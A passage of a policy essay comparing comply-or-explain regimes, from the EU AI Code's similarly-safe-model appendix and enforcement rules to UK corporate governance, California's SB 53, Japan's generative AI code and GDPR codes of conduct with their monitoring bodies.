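If the model qualifies, the signatory does not have to have independent evaluators test it for that risk before release, or give outside evaluators free access to study it afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk the signatory has identified, the signatory also does not have to update the Model Report every six months. It does not have to publish a summary of the report either. It must still assess the model internally, keep its safety and security measures in place, report serious incidents and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

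Suppose Norvale has fully assessed a model called Alder for cyberattack risk and wants to release two smaller ones, Birch and Cedar. It tests all three on two benchmarks of 400 tasks each.

| Model | Finds a software flaw | Exploits a software flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Alder (reference) | 40% | 30% |
| Birch | 39% | 31% |
| Cedar | 33% | 24% |

Cedar easily meets the second condition. Birch scores one point higher than Alder on the second benchmark, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 400 tasks, a score of 40% has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 400), or about 2.4 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Norvale could therefore call the extra point negligible and treat Birch as similarly safe.

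But the same noise means that Birch might really be several points better than Alder. To be 95% confident that a new model was no more capable than Alder, Norvale would need it to score between five and six points lower on each benchmark, as Cedar does. (A smaller gap might be enough if Norvale compared the models' results task by task.) Birch qualifies under a "negligible margin of error" but may well not under a "sufficiently wide safety margin". The Code doesn't give a figure for either, so Norvale chooses one and the AI Office can object only afterwards.

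Equal scores also become less informative as models improve. If Alder and its successor both solved 98% of the tasks, the benchmarks would not show whether the successor could do much harder ones.

Meta has made a similar comparison under its own framework. Muse Spark Contemplating adds an extended reasoning mode to Muse Spark, in which several agents work on a problem together. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* concludes that the new version stayed at the same risk levels as the original. Meta's levels are broad, so a model can become more capable without moving up one. Appendix 2 would probably be stricter, because extended reasoning tends to raise benchmark scores and Meta would have to show that any increase was minor. Meta still evaluated the new version in all three of its risk areas, rather than using the comparison to avoid testing.

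### Whether small steps can add up

Suppose Norvale now releases ten successors to Alder, each scoring one point higher than the last at finding flaws. Norvale compares each model only with its predecessor and treats every gain as minor. The tenth scores 50%, and no outside evaluator has tested any of the ten. A one-point gain is well within the noise, but the ten-point gap between Alder and the tenth model is almost three standard errors.

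The Code probably forbids this. A reference model released since July 2025 must have undergone the full risk assessment. If a comparison later fails, Appendix 2 also provides for signatories to complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment. This implies that a model released with those parts exempted or reduced has not undergone the full assessment and cannot serve as a reference itself. If so, Norvale must compare all ten models with Alder, and well before the tenth it could no longer plausibly call the gain minor.

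Norvale might reply that the Code did not require an external evaluation of the first successor, so the assessment was complete without one. The appendix does not expressly exclude this reading. But signatories must interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and ten releases without outside testing would defeat that purpose. The drafters could settle the question by adding one sentence that requires every comparison to be made against a fully assessed model.

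The reference model can also turn out to be dangerous. Suppose criminals use Alder to break into a power company in a way Norvale's assessment missed. Alder may then lose its status as a safe reference model. If it does, Norvale has six months to find another reference for Birch and Cedar or complete the work it skipped. Appendix 2 doesn't require Norvale to withdraw the two models in the meantime, though the AI Office could order it to, and Norvale's other commitments might oblige it to act sooner.

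### Enforcement since August 2026

The procedural rules for enforcement, which circulated earlier as a draft, are now final. The European Commission adopted them on 20 July as *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), and they took effect on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers did.

The rules on testing matter most to developers outside the Code because they can expect more testing. When the Commission demands access to a model, it must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. It can ask for the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and it can have as much access as the developer's own employees. It may also require the developer to turn off logging of the testers' activity. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must check their contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, and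 the developer may raise concerns about the experts' independence.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement.

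The burden of proof probably shifts from the developer to the Commission when the Commission moves from asking questions to imposing a fine. A developer outside the Code must show that its means of compliance are adequate, so doubts count against it during questioning. But to fine the developer, the Commission must find that it broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and may have to defend that finding in court. A weak explanation is therefore more likely to lead at first to further questions, a model evaluation or a request for stronger safeguards than to a fine.

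A developer cannot obtain permanent clearance for an alternative. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the proceedings, but it can reopen them if the developer gave incomplete or misleading information or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court. The Commission could therefore fine Norvale in 2032 for its traffic cap, even if Norvale heard no complaint about it in 2027.

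The AI Office has begun enforcement by requesting information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports that its requests of 24 August were headed "Simple request for information" but were less simple than that suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. He infers that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Strictly, a developer that hasn't signed must comply with the Act, not with the Code's chapters. If Mätzler is right about what the AI Office expects, it is already using the Code to assess developers that rejected it.

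Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, including how they physically protect their infrastructure. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders and how they monitor a model after release. Separately, it asked about copyright at more than 30 companies that had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered earlier informal questions.

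Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but she said some developers of advanced models had received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. This suggests that informal cooperation can spare a developer formal questions. Without the names, however, outsiders cannot tell whether developers that refused the Code received more requests, as paragraph 95 warned. A company that ignores a request will receive a second one, and can be fined if it fails to answer that.

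The AI Office also has other sources of information. In a notice on enforcement, the European Commission wrote that most of the relevant providers had signed the Code and that it had held technical discussions with providers since 2025. Companies that build products on a model now submit complaints through the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which opened two days before the enforcement powers took effect. These companies may notice problems that a developer's explanation leaves out.

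As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have issued any decision on what makes an alternative "adequate". Officials and developers are working out what the term means in private correspondence, much of which the Commission must keep confidential. A developer considering an alternative cannot see which explanations satisfied the AI Office, and investors and the public cannot judge whether it was right to accept them.

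## Explanations judged by investors and the public

The AI Office reads developers' explanations in private. In company law, by contrast, companies have for more than thirty years published their reasons for departing from a code, and their shareholders decide whether to accept them. California, New York and Japan now also rely on AI companies to publish what they do. Experience in company law gives some reason for caution, because British companies follow most of their code but often explain their departures badly, and investors have tended to object only once profits fall.

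### From the Cadbury Report to EU law

The idea comes from the Cadbury Committee, which published a Code of Best Practice for British listed companies in 1992 after a series of corporate scandals. Companies could depart from its provisions if they explained why (Cheffins and Reddy, *Thirty Years and Done*, 2022). According to the Institute of Directors (IoD) in *From principles to prosperity*, the committee meant companies to follow the code "in the light of their own particular circumstances". For example, a supermarket chain run by its founding family and a global drug company may reasonably want different boards.

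Cadbury's code grew into the Combined Code of 1998 and then the UK Corporate Governance Code, which the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) last revised in 2024. Every company must apply the current code's broad principles but may depart from its more specific provisions. For example, the provisions recommend that a chair be independent when appointed and leave after nine years, and that an outsider help review the board's performance at least every three years.

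The stock market's listing rules give the code its legal force. HSF Kramer's *FRC guidance on comply or explain reporting* cites the rule that requires a company to disclose any provision it has not complied with and explain why. The Financial Conduct Authority, which enforces the listing rules, can act against a company that discloses nothing or publishes a false statement. But the accounting scholar Shrives points out that no regulation governs the content of an explanation. The preamble to the Combined Code left the market to judge explanations: "It must be for shareholders and others to evaluate this part".

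Article 20 of the EU's accounting directive (2013/34/EU) applies the same approach to companies listed on the EU's regulated markets. Each company must publish a statement that names the code it follows, identifies the parts it departs from and gives its reasons. The auditor checks that the explanation is there but does not have to judge its quality.

In a 2011 consultation paper, the Commission suggested that regulators, rather than shareholders, should decide whether an explanation was adequate, according to CFA Institute's *To Comply or Not to Comply?* (2012). The institute, an association of investment professionals, objected that this would lead to more prescriptive rules and weaken shareholders' rights.

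The Commission's 2014 recommendation on the quality of corporate governance reporting left shareholders to judge companies' explanations but aimed to make those explanations more informative. For each departure, a company should state what it did differently and why, how it reached the decision and, if the departure is temporary, when it expects to comply. If it has adopted another measure, it should also explain how that measure achieves the purpose of the one it replaces. Norvale faces a similar question about its traffic cap. However, the recommendation is not binding, and a company that gives a poor explanation faces no consequences unless shareholders impose them.

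### What companies write

Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate governance in the UK*, followed 245 large non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. They found that compliance rose steadily and that companies often used standard wording to explain their departures. An earlier version of the work, also called *Corporate Governance in the UK* (Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno, 2005), gives the detailed counts. It covers eight provisions of the Combined Code over 1,286 company-years, and companies complied with a provision in 8,712 of 10,288 possible instances (84.7%). The share of companies that departed from at least one of the eight provisions fell from more than 90% in 1998 to 44% in 2004.

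That leaves 1,576 departures. Companies gave no explanation for about 17% of them, although the code required one. The researchers classed an explanation as specific if it mentioned a verifiable fact about the company and as general if it did not. Roughly two in ten departures had a specific explanation and six in ten had a general one. GlaxoSmithKline gave a specific explanation for employing its executive directors on two years' notice instead of one. It argued that it had to compete for executives worldwide and that the longer contracts helped to protect its intellectual property. Reuters gave a general explanation in 1999, saying only that it considered a senior independent director "to be unnecessary at present".

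This method was lenient because an explanation could be specific without being a good reason, so the share of sound explanations may have been lower than two in ten. *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (2012) reports more favourable results from a later survey by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton. Half of the FTSE 350, the largest companies on the London market, reported full compliance. Two thirds of the others explained themselves in meaningful detail, and none failed to explain. Reporting may well have improved after 2004, but "meaningful detail" is a matter of judgement, and Grant Thornton may have been easier to satisfy.

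Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts (2013), in *Applying the ‘comply-or-explain’ principle*, study explanations as tactics for making a departure look legitimate. They had compared British and German companies in an earlier paper, *Applying ‘Comply-or-Explain’* (2009). If explanations do work as tactics, a company may choose an argument for its effect on readers, and the reason in the annual report may not be the one the directors discussed. Sorting explanations by type can show which arguments companies use, but learning which are true would require evidence from inside the company.

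The FRC now reviews a sample of annual reports every year. Its *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) shows that 73 companies disclosed a departure from the code in the 2022 review, 63 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 25 out of 100 in 2025. Pensions probably account for part of the fall. Under the code, companies should align executives' pension contributions with those of other staff. Many companies used to explain why they had not, but only three did so in 2025.

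In November 2026, the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) reported that the number had risen again, to 39 companies out of 100. With samples of 100, a rise from 25 to 39 is a little more than two standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The companies were reporting against the 2024 version of the code for the first time, which may have contributed. The FRC welcomed the departures but found the quality of the explanations inconsistent.

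The 2025 review includes an example of an explanation the FRC considers weak. A company had not brought in an outsider to review its board, and said an anonymous internal questionnaire was enough to produce honest feedback. The FRC would have liked to know when an outsider had last reviewed the board, why none had done so this time, whether one would in future, and what the questionnaire had found. A frontier developer that used its own staff instead of outside testers could expect similar questions.

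All these figures count only departures that companies admitted, and shareholders cannot judge the reasons for a departure they have not heard about. In 2021 the FRC found that several companies in a sample had departed from the code without acknowledging it, including some that claimed full compliance (FRC's *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting*).

When it published new guidance in March 2026, the FRC (2026) acknowledged that companies, investors and their advisers had come to regard departures from the code with suspicion. As a result, companies declare full compliance even where another arrangement would serve their shareholders better. This may do little harm if the code is right. But it makes published explanations less likely to reveal better methods, because a company with a better method has reason to hide it or drop it.

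### Whether investors read the explanations

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues used share prices to test whether investors paid attention. They compared companies that complied fully or gave specific explanations with companies that gave general explanations or none. The first group's shares returned about 5% a year more, and the gap exceeded 12% after the researchers controlled for company size and the ratio of book value to market value. Companies that departed from the code and gave specific reasons did about as well as companies that complied.

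If investors had studied the explanations, they would have marked down the second group's shares at once, leaving little difference in later returns. The researchers conclude that the explanations contained useful information that share prices did not fully reflect. This result needs caution because the gap in returns seems too large to earn just by reading annual reports, and the researchers did not control for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising. The comparison also doesn't show that writing a better explanation improves a company, since well-run companies may write better ones.

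Morrison, a British supermarket chain, is the paper's main example of how shareholders behave. It departed from six of the eight provisions and explained little. It had no non-executive directors, no audit committee and no formal remuneration committee. Shareholders apparently did not object while the company prospered. In 2004 Morrison took over a rival, Safeway, and then issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, followed quickly by three more. Its shares fell almost 40% behind the FTSE 100 index in a year. Shareholders pressed for change only after these losses, and in March 2005 the company began to appoint non-executive directors, who might have been more useful before the takeover.

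MacNeil and Li (2006), in *Comply or Explain*, found something similar among "serial non-compliers" in the FTSE 100. Investors appeared to tolerate non-compliance more readily when the share price had done well. MacNeil and Li suggest that investors rely on the price because comparing a company's arrangements with the code's is harder. They call the link only prima facie, and a good share price could also mean that the unusual arrangements worked. Their study leaves out companies that departed from the code once and complied after the first complaint, so it may make investors look more passive than they were.

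Canadian investors have been more active on at least one subject, the number of women on company boards. Bakke, Field and colleagues (2026) studied a Canadian comply-or-explain rule on this and found that, after the disclosures, investors increasingly approached companies with few women directors and voted against their boards. Shares in the companies most likely to be affected also rose unusually when the rule was announced. Such votes push companies to comply, but they are weak evidence that investors weigh explanations, because an investor can count the women on a board without reading the company's reasons.

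Luo and Salterio (2014), in *Governance Quality in a “Comply or Explain” Governance Disclosure Regime*, investigated whether companies in Canada use their freedom under comply or explain to adopt practices that suit them and add value. They scored boards against the 47 best practices in the Canadian code. Such a score allows many companies to be compared at once, but makes it hard to tell whether good boards raise a company's value or more valuable companies can simply afford them. Defenders of comply or explain could cite any gain in value at companies that choose their own arrangements, but company value, while a reasonable measure of corporate governance, is a poor measure of public safety.

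The proposed remedies differ widely. MacNeil and Li conclude that the benefits of a flexible code are overstated and that Britain could move it into company law. Cheffins and Reddy would abolish it, because much of its content is now irrelevant and the demands on companies have escalated. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues would decide provision by provision, dividing the number of specific explanations by the number of missing ones. If the result is below one, companies use their freedom more often to ignore the provision than to offer a better arrangement, and making it compulsory would lose little. The result was below one for the minimum share of non-executive directors, which almost all companies followed anyway. Companies gave many specific and varied reasons for departing from the provision on a senior independent director, so that choice was worth keeping. A regulator could apply the same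 test to the measures in an AI code once it had enough explanations to count.

### Safety frameworks in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, their work with third parties and the protection of their model weights. The statute doesn't specify which national and international standards a framework should address. A British company must explain each departure from the provisions of a known code, whereas a Californian developer can describe the standards it uses and omit those it doesn't. Norvale could describe its traffic cap and guarded machine hall without mentioning that other developers require two people to approve each access. Readers would have to know enough about security to notice the omission.

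SB 53 is stricter than the British code in one respect, because the state can fine a developer for breaking its published promises as well as for making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators were involved. Readers can therefore compare its promises with its reports.

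But penalties for breaking promises also give developers a reason to promise less. Norvale could commit to keeping outgoing traffic below 100 kilobytes a second, or to "limit outgoing traffic as appropriate". The first commitment gives readers much more information but is much easier to break, so a lawyer would probably recommend the second. Developers may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. They must describe the kind of material removed and the reason, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five years.

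New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, may reduce the vagueness. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53, but it requires more detailed frameworks. It also gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the 15 days California normally allows.

### Japan's code for generative AI

Japan's government approved a code on 25 August 2026 that adopts comply or explain by name for companies that develop or provide generative AI, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data*. The code covers intellectual property and transparency, so it is a precedent for the method but has little to do with catastrophic risk. It draws on stewardship codes for institutional investors and applies to foreign companies that offer their services in Japan.

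Under the *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency* from Japan's Cabinet Office, a company that accepts the code publishes a statement of how it implements each principle or why it does not. It should normally update the statement every year. It also notifies the Cabinet Office, which lists the companies and links to their statements but "will not review the content". The government planned to start accepting notifications around autumn, according to Automaton's *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data*.

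Japan's code is weaker than its British model because it does not bind anyone. A listed British company has to publish an explanation whether or not it likes the British code, while a company in Japan can ignore the Japanese one without explaining why. The companies on the Cabinet Office's list are therefore likely to be the more willing ones.

The code's choice of judges is more promising. It addresses explanations to users and to rights holders, such as writers and artists whose work may have gone into the training data. Rights holders have a direct interest in these explanations, and the code gives them a limited way to check them. Someone who is suing or preparing to sue can ask whether a company's training data included material from a particular web address, if the company can easily find out. A novelist who suspects that a model was trained on her website could use the answer to decide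 whether a lawsuit is worthwhile.

Other parts of the code are gentler with companies. It doesn't require them to disclose trade secrets or information about safety and security. It also asks everyone not to immediately criticise a company solely because it has left out some of the requested information. The government has supplied sample disclosures, including some for companies that choose to explain (Japan's Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency*). These will help smaller companies understand what to write, but the standard wording in British annual reports suggests that some companies will copy them.

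| | UK Corporate Governance Code | Japan's code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a company publish? | Yes, if it is listed | No | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer |
| What can readers compare it with? | The code's provisions | The code's principles | Whatever standards they know of |
| Who judges the content? | Shareholders | Users and rights holders | The public |
| What can the authorities punish? | Silence or falsehood | Nothing under the code | Silence, falsehood or a broken promise |

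### What companies disclosed about their White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of what AI companies publish when nobody compels them. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects including testing models for dangerous capabilities and protecting unreleased weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. A company scored a point for each indicator its documents showed it had met.

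The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had made its commitments only in July 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, took the top six places, each with at least 60%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. This commitment had three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Eleven of the sixteen companies, including Meta, scored zero.

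These scores measure disclosure, and a zero does not mean that a company left its weights unprotected. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and that companies may have good reasons to keep quiet about security. Norvale, for example, would be unwise to announce that its case against insiders rests on three months of door records. Some of the eleven companies also develop few models of their own. The study shows how little an outsider could have learned about security from what the companies published, even though they had publicly committed to it.

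Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it, and that companies report publicly on what they have done. Clearer commitments would help with most subjects, but the most convincing evidence of good security is often also the most useful to a thief. The AI Act's confidential reports to the AI Office avoid this problem but leave the public unable to judge.

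### Who bears the harm

Shareholders are reasonable judges of corporate governance because they lose money when it fails. If a board with no independent directors approves a foolish takeover, the shares fall, and an investor who distrusted the board could have sold beforehand. But much of the harm from an unsafe AI model would fall on people who own no shares in its developer and never chose to deal with the company.

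Suppose a safeguard would cost Norvale €30 million and remove a 2% chance of an attack that does €10 billion of damage. It would prevent €200 million of expected damage, so it is worth buying from society's point of view. But if Norvale itself would lose only €1 billion in such an attack, through lawsuits and departing customers, the safeguard would save its shareholders an expected €20 million, which is less than it costs. If Norvale wrote "We have not adopted this measure because it is too expensive", well-informed shareholders would have good reason to accept the explanation, and better reporting would not change their minds.

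Large investment funds are a partial exception. A pension fund that owns shares in Norvale may also own shares in the power company that the attackers shut down, which gives it some interest in preventing the attack. But the fund's losses would reflect only part of the damage and none of the injuries. Selling the Norvale shares does not remove the danger either, because they pass to someone who minds it less, although a lower share price may put some pressure on the developer.

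Judging whether a model is safe is also harder than checking whether a company has a separate chair and chief executive. Even in corporate governance, where the facts are simple and investors bear the losses themselves, they have often waited for bad results before asking questions. A developer's financial results could remain excellent until a serious accident, and if investors treat a rising share price as a sign that all is well, they will scrutinize the fastest-growing developers least.

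### What other readers can do with a published framework

Supporters of publication can reply that regulators, courts, employees and journalists read what companies publish, as well as shareholders. Some of these readers can take stronger action than selling shares.

Employees are probably the most important, because they know what happens in practice. An outsider who reads that two people approve every access to Norvale's weights has to take it on trust, but an engineer who works there knows whether colleagues share passwords to save time. California's general whistleblower law protects employees from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has violated a statute, such as SB 53, and report it to the authorities. As Kodama and Chen note, this can include a violation of the developer's published safety policy. SB 53 itself adds protection for staff responsible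 for assessing or managing risk when they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and give monthly updates to whoever raised one. A published framework helps an employee who thinks security is lax, because they can point to the sentence the company is breaking instead of offering only an opinion.

Regulators benefit similarly. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Officials can compare these with the framework and ask about discrepancies. In a lawsuit after an accident, a victim's lawyers might use the framework as evidence of what the developer itself considered necessary. Journalists can compare successive versions of the framework and question the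 developer about the justification it must publish for any material change.

This is a good answer to the objection that nobody with the right incentives reads the explanations, but it helps less with frameworks that are weak from the start. An employee, an official or a journalist can show that Norvale broke its promise to cap outgoing traffic. If Norvale promised only to limit traffic "as appropriate", there may be nothing to report, however easy the weights are to steal. Under SB 53, the state can punish a developer for departing from its framework, but it has no general power to reject a framework for inadequate safeguards. Public criticism may still shame a developer into improving a weak framework, particularly if its competitors have published better ones. That depends on whether critics can recognize a weak framework and whether the developer has published enough for them to judge.

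## Data protection codes with their own monitoring bodies

Readers of a published safety framework can seldom find out whether the company follows it. One remedy is the system of monitored codes in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. An industry association can write a code of conduct, a public authority approves it, and an accredited private body checks the companies that join. Few industries have adopted such codes, partly because monitoring costs money and the legal benefit of joining is small.

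### From draft to approved code

The European Union's GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), places duties on controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and on processors, which handle the data for them. A hospital that stores patient records with a cloud company is a controller, and the cloud company is its processor. Under Article 40, an association representing a group of controllers or processors may write a code specifying how the law applies to them.

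The association submits its draft to a national data protection authority. *Guidelines 1/2019 on Codes of Conduct and Monitoring Bodies under Regulation 2016/679* (2019), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, explains what the authority looks for. The association must show that it represents its sector, that the code addresses a real problem there and that its safeguards are good enough. The rules must also be concrete enough to test. Unsuccessful drafts had often just restated the law. Telling cloud companies to "keep data secure", for example, would add nothing, but an inspector could check whether they met a 24-hour deadline for telling a customer about a breach.

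If the code covers only one country, the national authority decides alone. For a cross-border code, one or two other authorities help with the review, and every authority concerned has 30 days to respond to the draft approval. The EDPB then gives an opinion, and the lead authority decides whether to keep or amend its draft decision. Several of these steps have deadlines, but the lead authority only has to finish its assessment within a "reasonable period of time". The EDPB discourages associations from negotiating the text during the assessment. If the authority refuses a draft code, the association has to submit a new one.

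A code for private companies must also name a monitoring body. Under Article 41, the authority accredits this body only if it has shown its independence and expertise, has procedures for checking members and handling complaints, and has no conflict of interest. When a member breaks the code, the body must act, for instance by warning the member, setting a deadline for fixing the breach, or suspending or expelling the member, and then tell the authority what it did and why. The authority keeps all its powers over the member, and it must withdraw the monitoring body's accreditation if the body no longer meets the conditions.

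### What joining a code is worth

Following an approved code counts as one element in demonstrating compliance for controllers (Article 24(3)), processors (Article 28(5)) and security (Article 32(3)). An authority considering a fine must also take adherence into account under Article 83(2)(j). But the EDPB warns that adherence does not by itself guarantee compliance or give immunity from sanctions. The protection is therefore about as weak as that of the AI Code, which also creates no presumption of conformity.

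Suppose a cloud company expects a 1% chance each year of a €2 million fine, and membership would reduce the fine by a quarter. The reduction is worth €5,000 a year, which might not cover the cost of staff time for an annual inspection.

Attracting customers is probably a better reason to join. A hospital is allowed to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of data protection, and it can hardly inspect a cloud company's data centre itself. If the company follows an approved code, the hospital has some evidence of those guarantees, and one inspection under the code can reassure thousands of customers. This may explain why the first two cross-border codes both came from the cloud industry.

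A code can also provide a legal basis for sending personal data abroad, under Article 46(2)(e), if the foreign recipient makes a binding commitment to follow it. This would help most where the Commission has not found the destination's law "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. However, the Commission must first give the code "general validity" by implementing act, a power that the Digital Omnibus removed from the AI Act but that remains in the GDPR. Neither of the first two cloud codes covered transfers when the authorities approved them, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2021). In July 2025, SCOPE Europe, which monitors one of them, was still helping to develop a module for transfers.

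A company that stays outside a code does not have to explain how it departs from it. It is subject only to the general accountability principle in Article 5(2), which requires it to comply with the GDPR and be able to demonstrate that it does. If the AI Act worked this way, Norvale could use its traffic cap without mentioning two-person approval. It would still need evidence that its weights were safe, but it would not be expected to provide a gap analysis.

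This places little burden on companies that take the alternative route, which should encourage them to try other methods. It also means authorities do not routinely collect comparisons between those methods and the code's. If a company outside a code finds a better way to protect data, the organization that wrote the code may never learn of it. Even if it does, it needs the authority's approval again before it can add a new rule.

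### The EU Cloud Code of Conduct

The Belgian data protection authority approved the EU Cloud Code of Conduct on 20 May 2021 (JD Supra, *First EU-wide Codes of Conduct for Cloud services*). The code applies to the whole cloud market, from rented computing power to finished software. SCOPE Europe, a company in Brussels, monitors compliance. It assesses each provider when the provider joins and every year afterwards, and carries out extra assessments when it thinks they are appropriate.

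A provider can reach one of three levels of compliance. According to JD Supra, the level depends on how much evidence the provider submits. A customer can therefore infer from a higher level that the monitor had more evidence to assess, but cannot infer that the provider protects data better.

Microsoft's *EU Cloud Code of Conduct*, a page for its customers, describes how its Azure cloud reached the second level with the help of certificates it already held under three international standards on information security and privacy. Reusing other auditors' work saves money, but SCOPE Europe may repeat any mistake those auditors made. The verification covers only a specified list of Azure services, so a hospital needs to check that the service it is buying is on the list.

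IBM also reached the second level, in June 2023, and Huawei's European cloud business joined in March 2024, according to SCOPE Europe. The code has thus attracted large companies with established compliance departments and many business customers, and such companies have the most to gain from a recognised mark.

There is little public evidence of complaints or sanctions under the code, and SCOPE Europe does not appear to have announced the expulsion of any provider. This may be because companies that volunteer for annual inspections are unusually careful, or because business customers settle their disputes privately. It may also be because the monitor is lenient. To distinguish these explanations, an outsider would need to know how many problems the assessments found and how many the providers fixed.

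### When members pay their inspector

SCOPE Europe's income comes from the companies it monitors. Its *Code Specific Provisions EU Cloud CoC* provide for a fee that the code's members pay collectively, plus charges for individual services. A company pays for each assessment and for any complaint against it that the Complaints Committee upholds.

The charge for upheld complaints gives the monitor a small incentive to be strict, but the assessment fees probably matter more. Suppose 30 members each pay €20,000 a year for assessments, and the monitor charges €5,000 for each upheld complaint. If a company leaves because the monitor upheld a complaint against it, the monitor gains €5,000 once and loses €20,000 every year. It would still have 97% of its assessment income, so it could afford to be strict with one company, but losing several at once would be a bigger risk.

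SCOPE Europe's other roles complicate its position as monitor, because it helps to develop rules that it later enforces. In a newsletter, it described itself as the "accredited monitoring body, lead negotiator and secretariat" of the code, and the register in the EDPB's *Codes of conduct* lists it as both the code's owner and its monitor. It also belongs to SRIW, a German association for self-regulation in the information industry. The two organisations had the same managing director in 2019, when they commented jointly on the EDPB's draft guidelines for monitors (*EDPB Codes of Conduct Guidelines*, 2019).

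The GDPR permits this kind of arrangement, subject to safeguards. A monitor may be part of the association that owns the code, but it should then control its own budget and have separate staff and management. If it helped to write the code, it must show how it limits the resulting conflict of interest, perhaps by keeping the people who wrote the rules away from inspections. Members cannot dismiss the monitor without the authority's agreement. The Belgian authority accredited SCOPE Europe, so it was evidently satisfied with the company's precautions.

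These safeguards protect the monitor from direct orders better than from the fear of losing customers, because a monitor that controls its own budget still has to raise the money for it. The authority's strongest sanction is also awkward to use, because withdrawing accreditation from a code's only monitor can suspend the code and hurt members that did nothing wrong. The EDPB therefore advises authorities to give a failing monitor a chance to improve first, where circumstances permit.

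The code of CISPE, an association of cloud infrastructure providers, reduces some of these problems by using outside monitors. The French authority accredited three between June and October 2021: EY CertifyPoint, the testing laboratory LNE and Bureau Veritas Italia. All three belong to organisations with other business and a wider reputation to protect, and the code could continue to operate if it lost one of them. But if members can choose their monitor, the three may compete for clients, and a company that expects compliance problems will look for the most lenient one.

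The only other cross-border code, for companies that provide services in clinical research, went back to an internal monitor, the Supervisory Committee of the code's owner, the federation EUCROF. datenschutz notizen's *EDPB publishes Opinion on the Code of Conduct for Service Providers* reports that the EDPB published its opinion on the code in June 2024, which was six years after the GDPR took effect.

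### Why there are so few codes

In its 2024 report on the GDPR, the Commission counted two cross-border codes and six national ones, and SCOPE Europe's *Echoes of synergy* repeats these figures. The national count was probably too low, because the EDPB register and an older version of it list dates before mid-2024 for at least nine national codes or their monitors.

By August 2026, the register contained three cross-border codes and at least 24 national ones. *GDPR codes of conduct* (2026), which the French authority CNIL compiled in April, lists 21 in total, apparently because it omits most of the Austrian codes. Either total is small for a law that covers almost every organisation in some thirty countries. The codes cover groups as varied as Polish opinion pollsters, Austrian insurance brokers, German makers of water meters and Danish parish councils. The parish councils' code has no accredited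 monitor, presumably because the GDPR exempts public bodies from that requirement.

The number of codes is only a rough measure of success, because a code for insurance brokers might cover thousands of small firms while one for credit agencies might cover a handful. The share of eligible companies that have joined would be a better measure, but the register does not include membership figures.

Companies have blamed the low numbers on slow approval, authorities that show little interest, and burdensome requirements, including the need for an accredited monitor. A monitor needs trained staff and a complaints procedure however few members a code has, so small industries find it hardest to pay for one. SCOPE Europe has called for clearer procedures and more encouragement from the authorities, but it sells monitoring services and would benefit from both.

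Faster approval would help associations that already want a code, but it wouldn't make membership more valuable. A company that doesn't join a GDPR code faces no extra questions and doesn't have to explain why, so it loses little by staying out. The AI Code gives developers a stronger reason to sign, because those that don't may face more questions. This may partly explain why most of the relevant developers have signed, but it also makes the alternative route less attractive than it is under the GDPR.

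### Would a private monitor suit frontier AI?

The AI Code has no accredited monitor. The AI Office oversees it directly, and signatories use their Taskforce to discuss how to apply it. The AI Office announced the Taskforce on 2 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2026).

| | GDPR code | The AI Code |
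|---|---|---|
| Who writes it? | An industry association | Independent experts |
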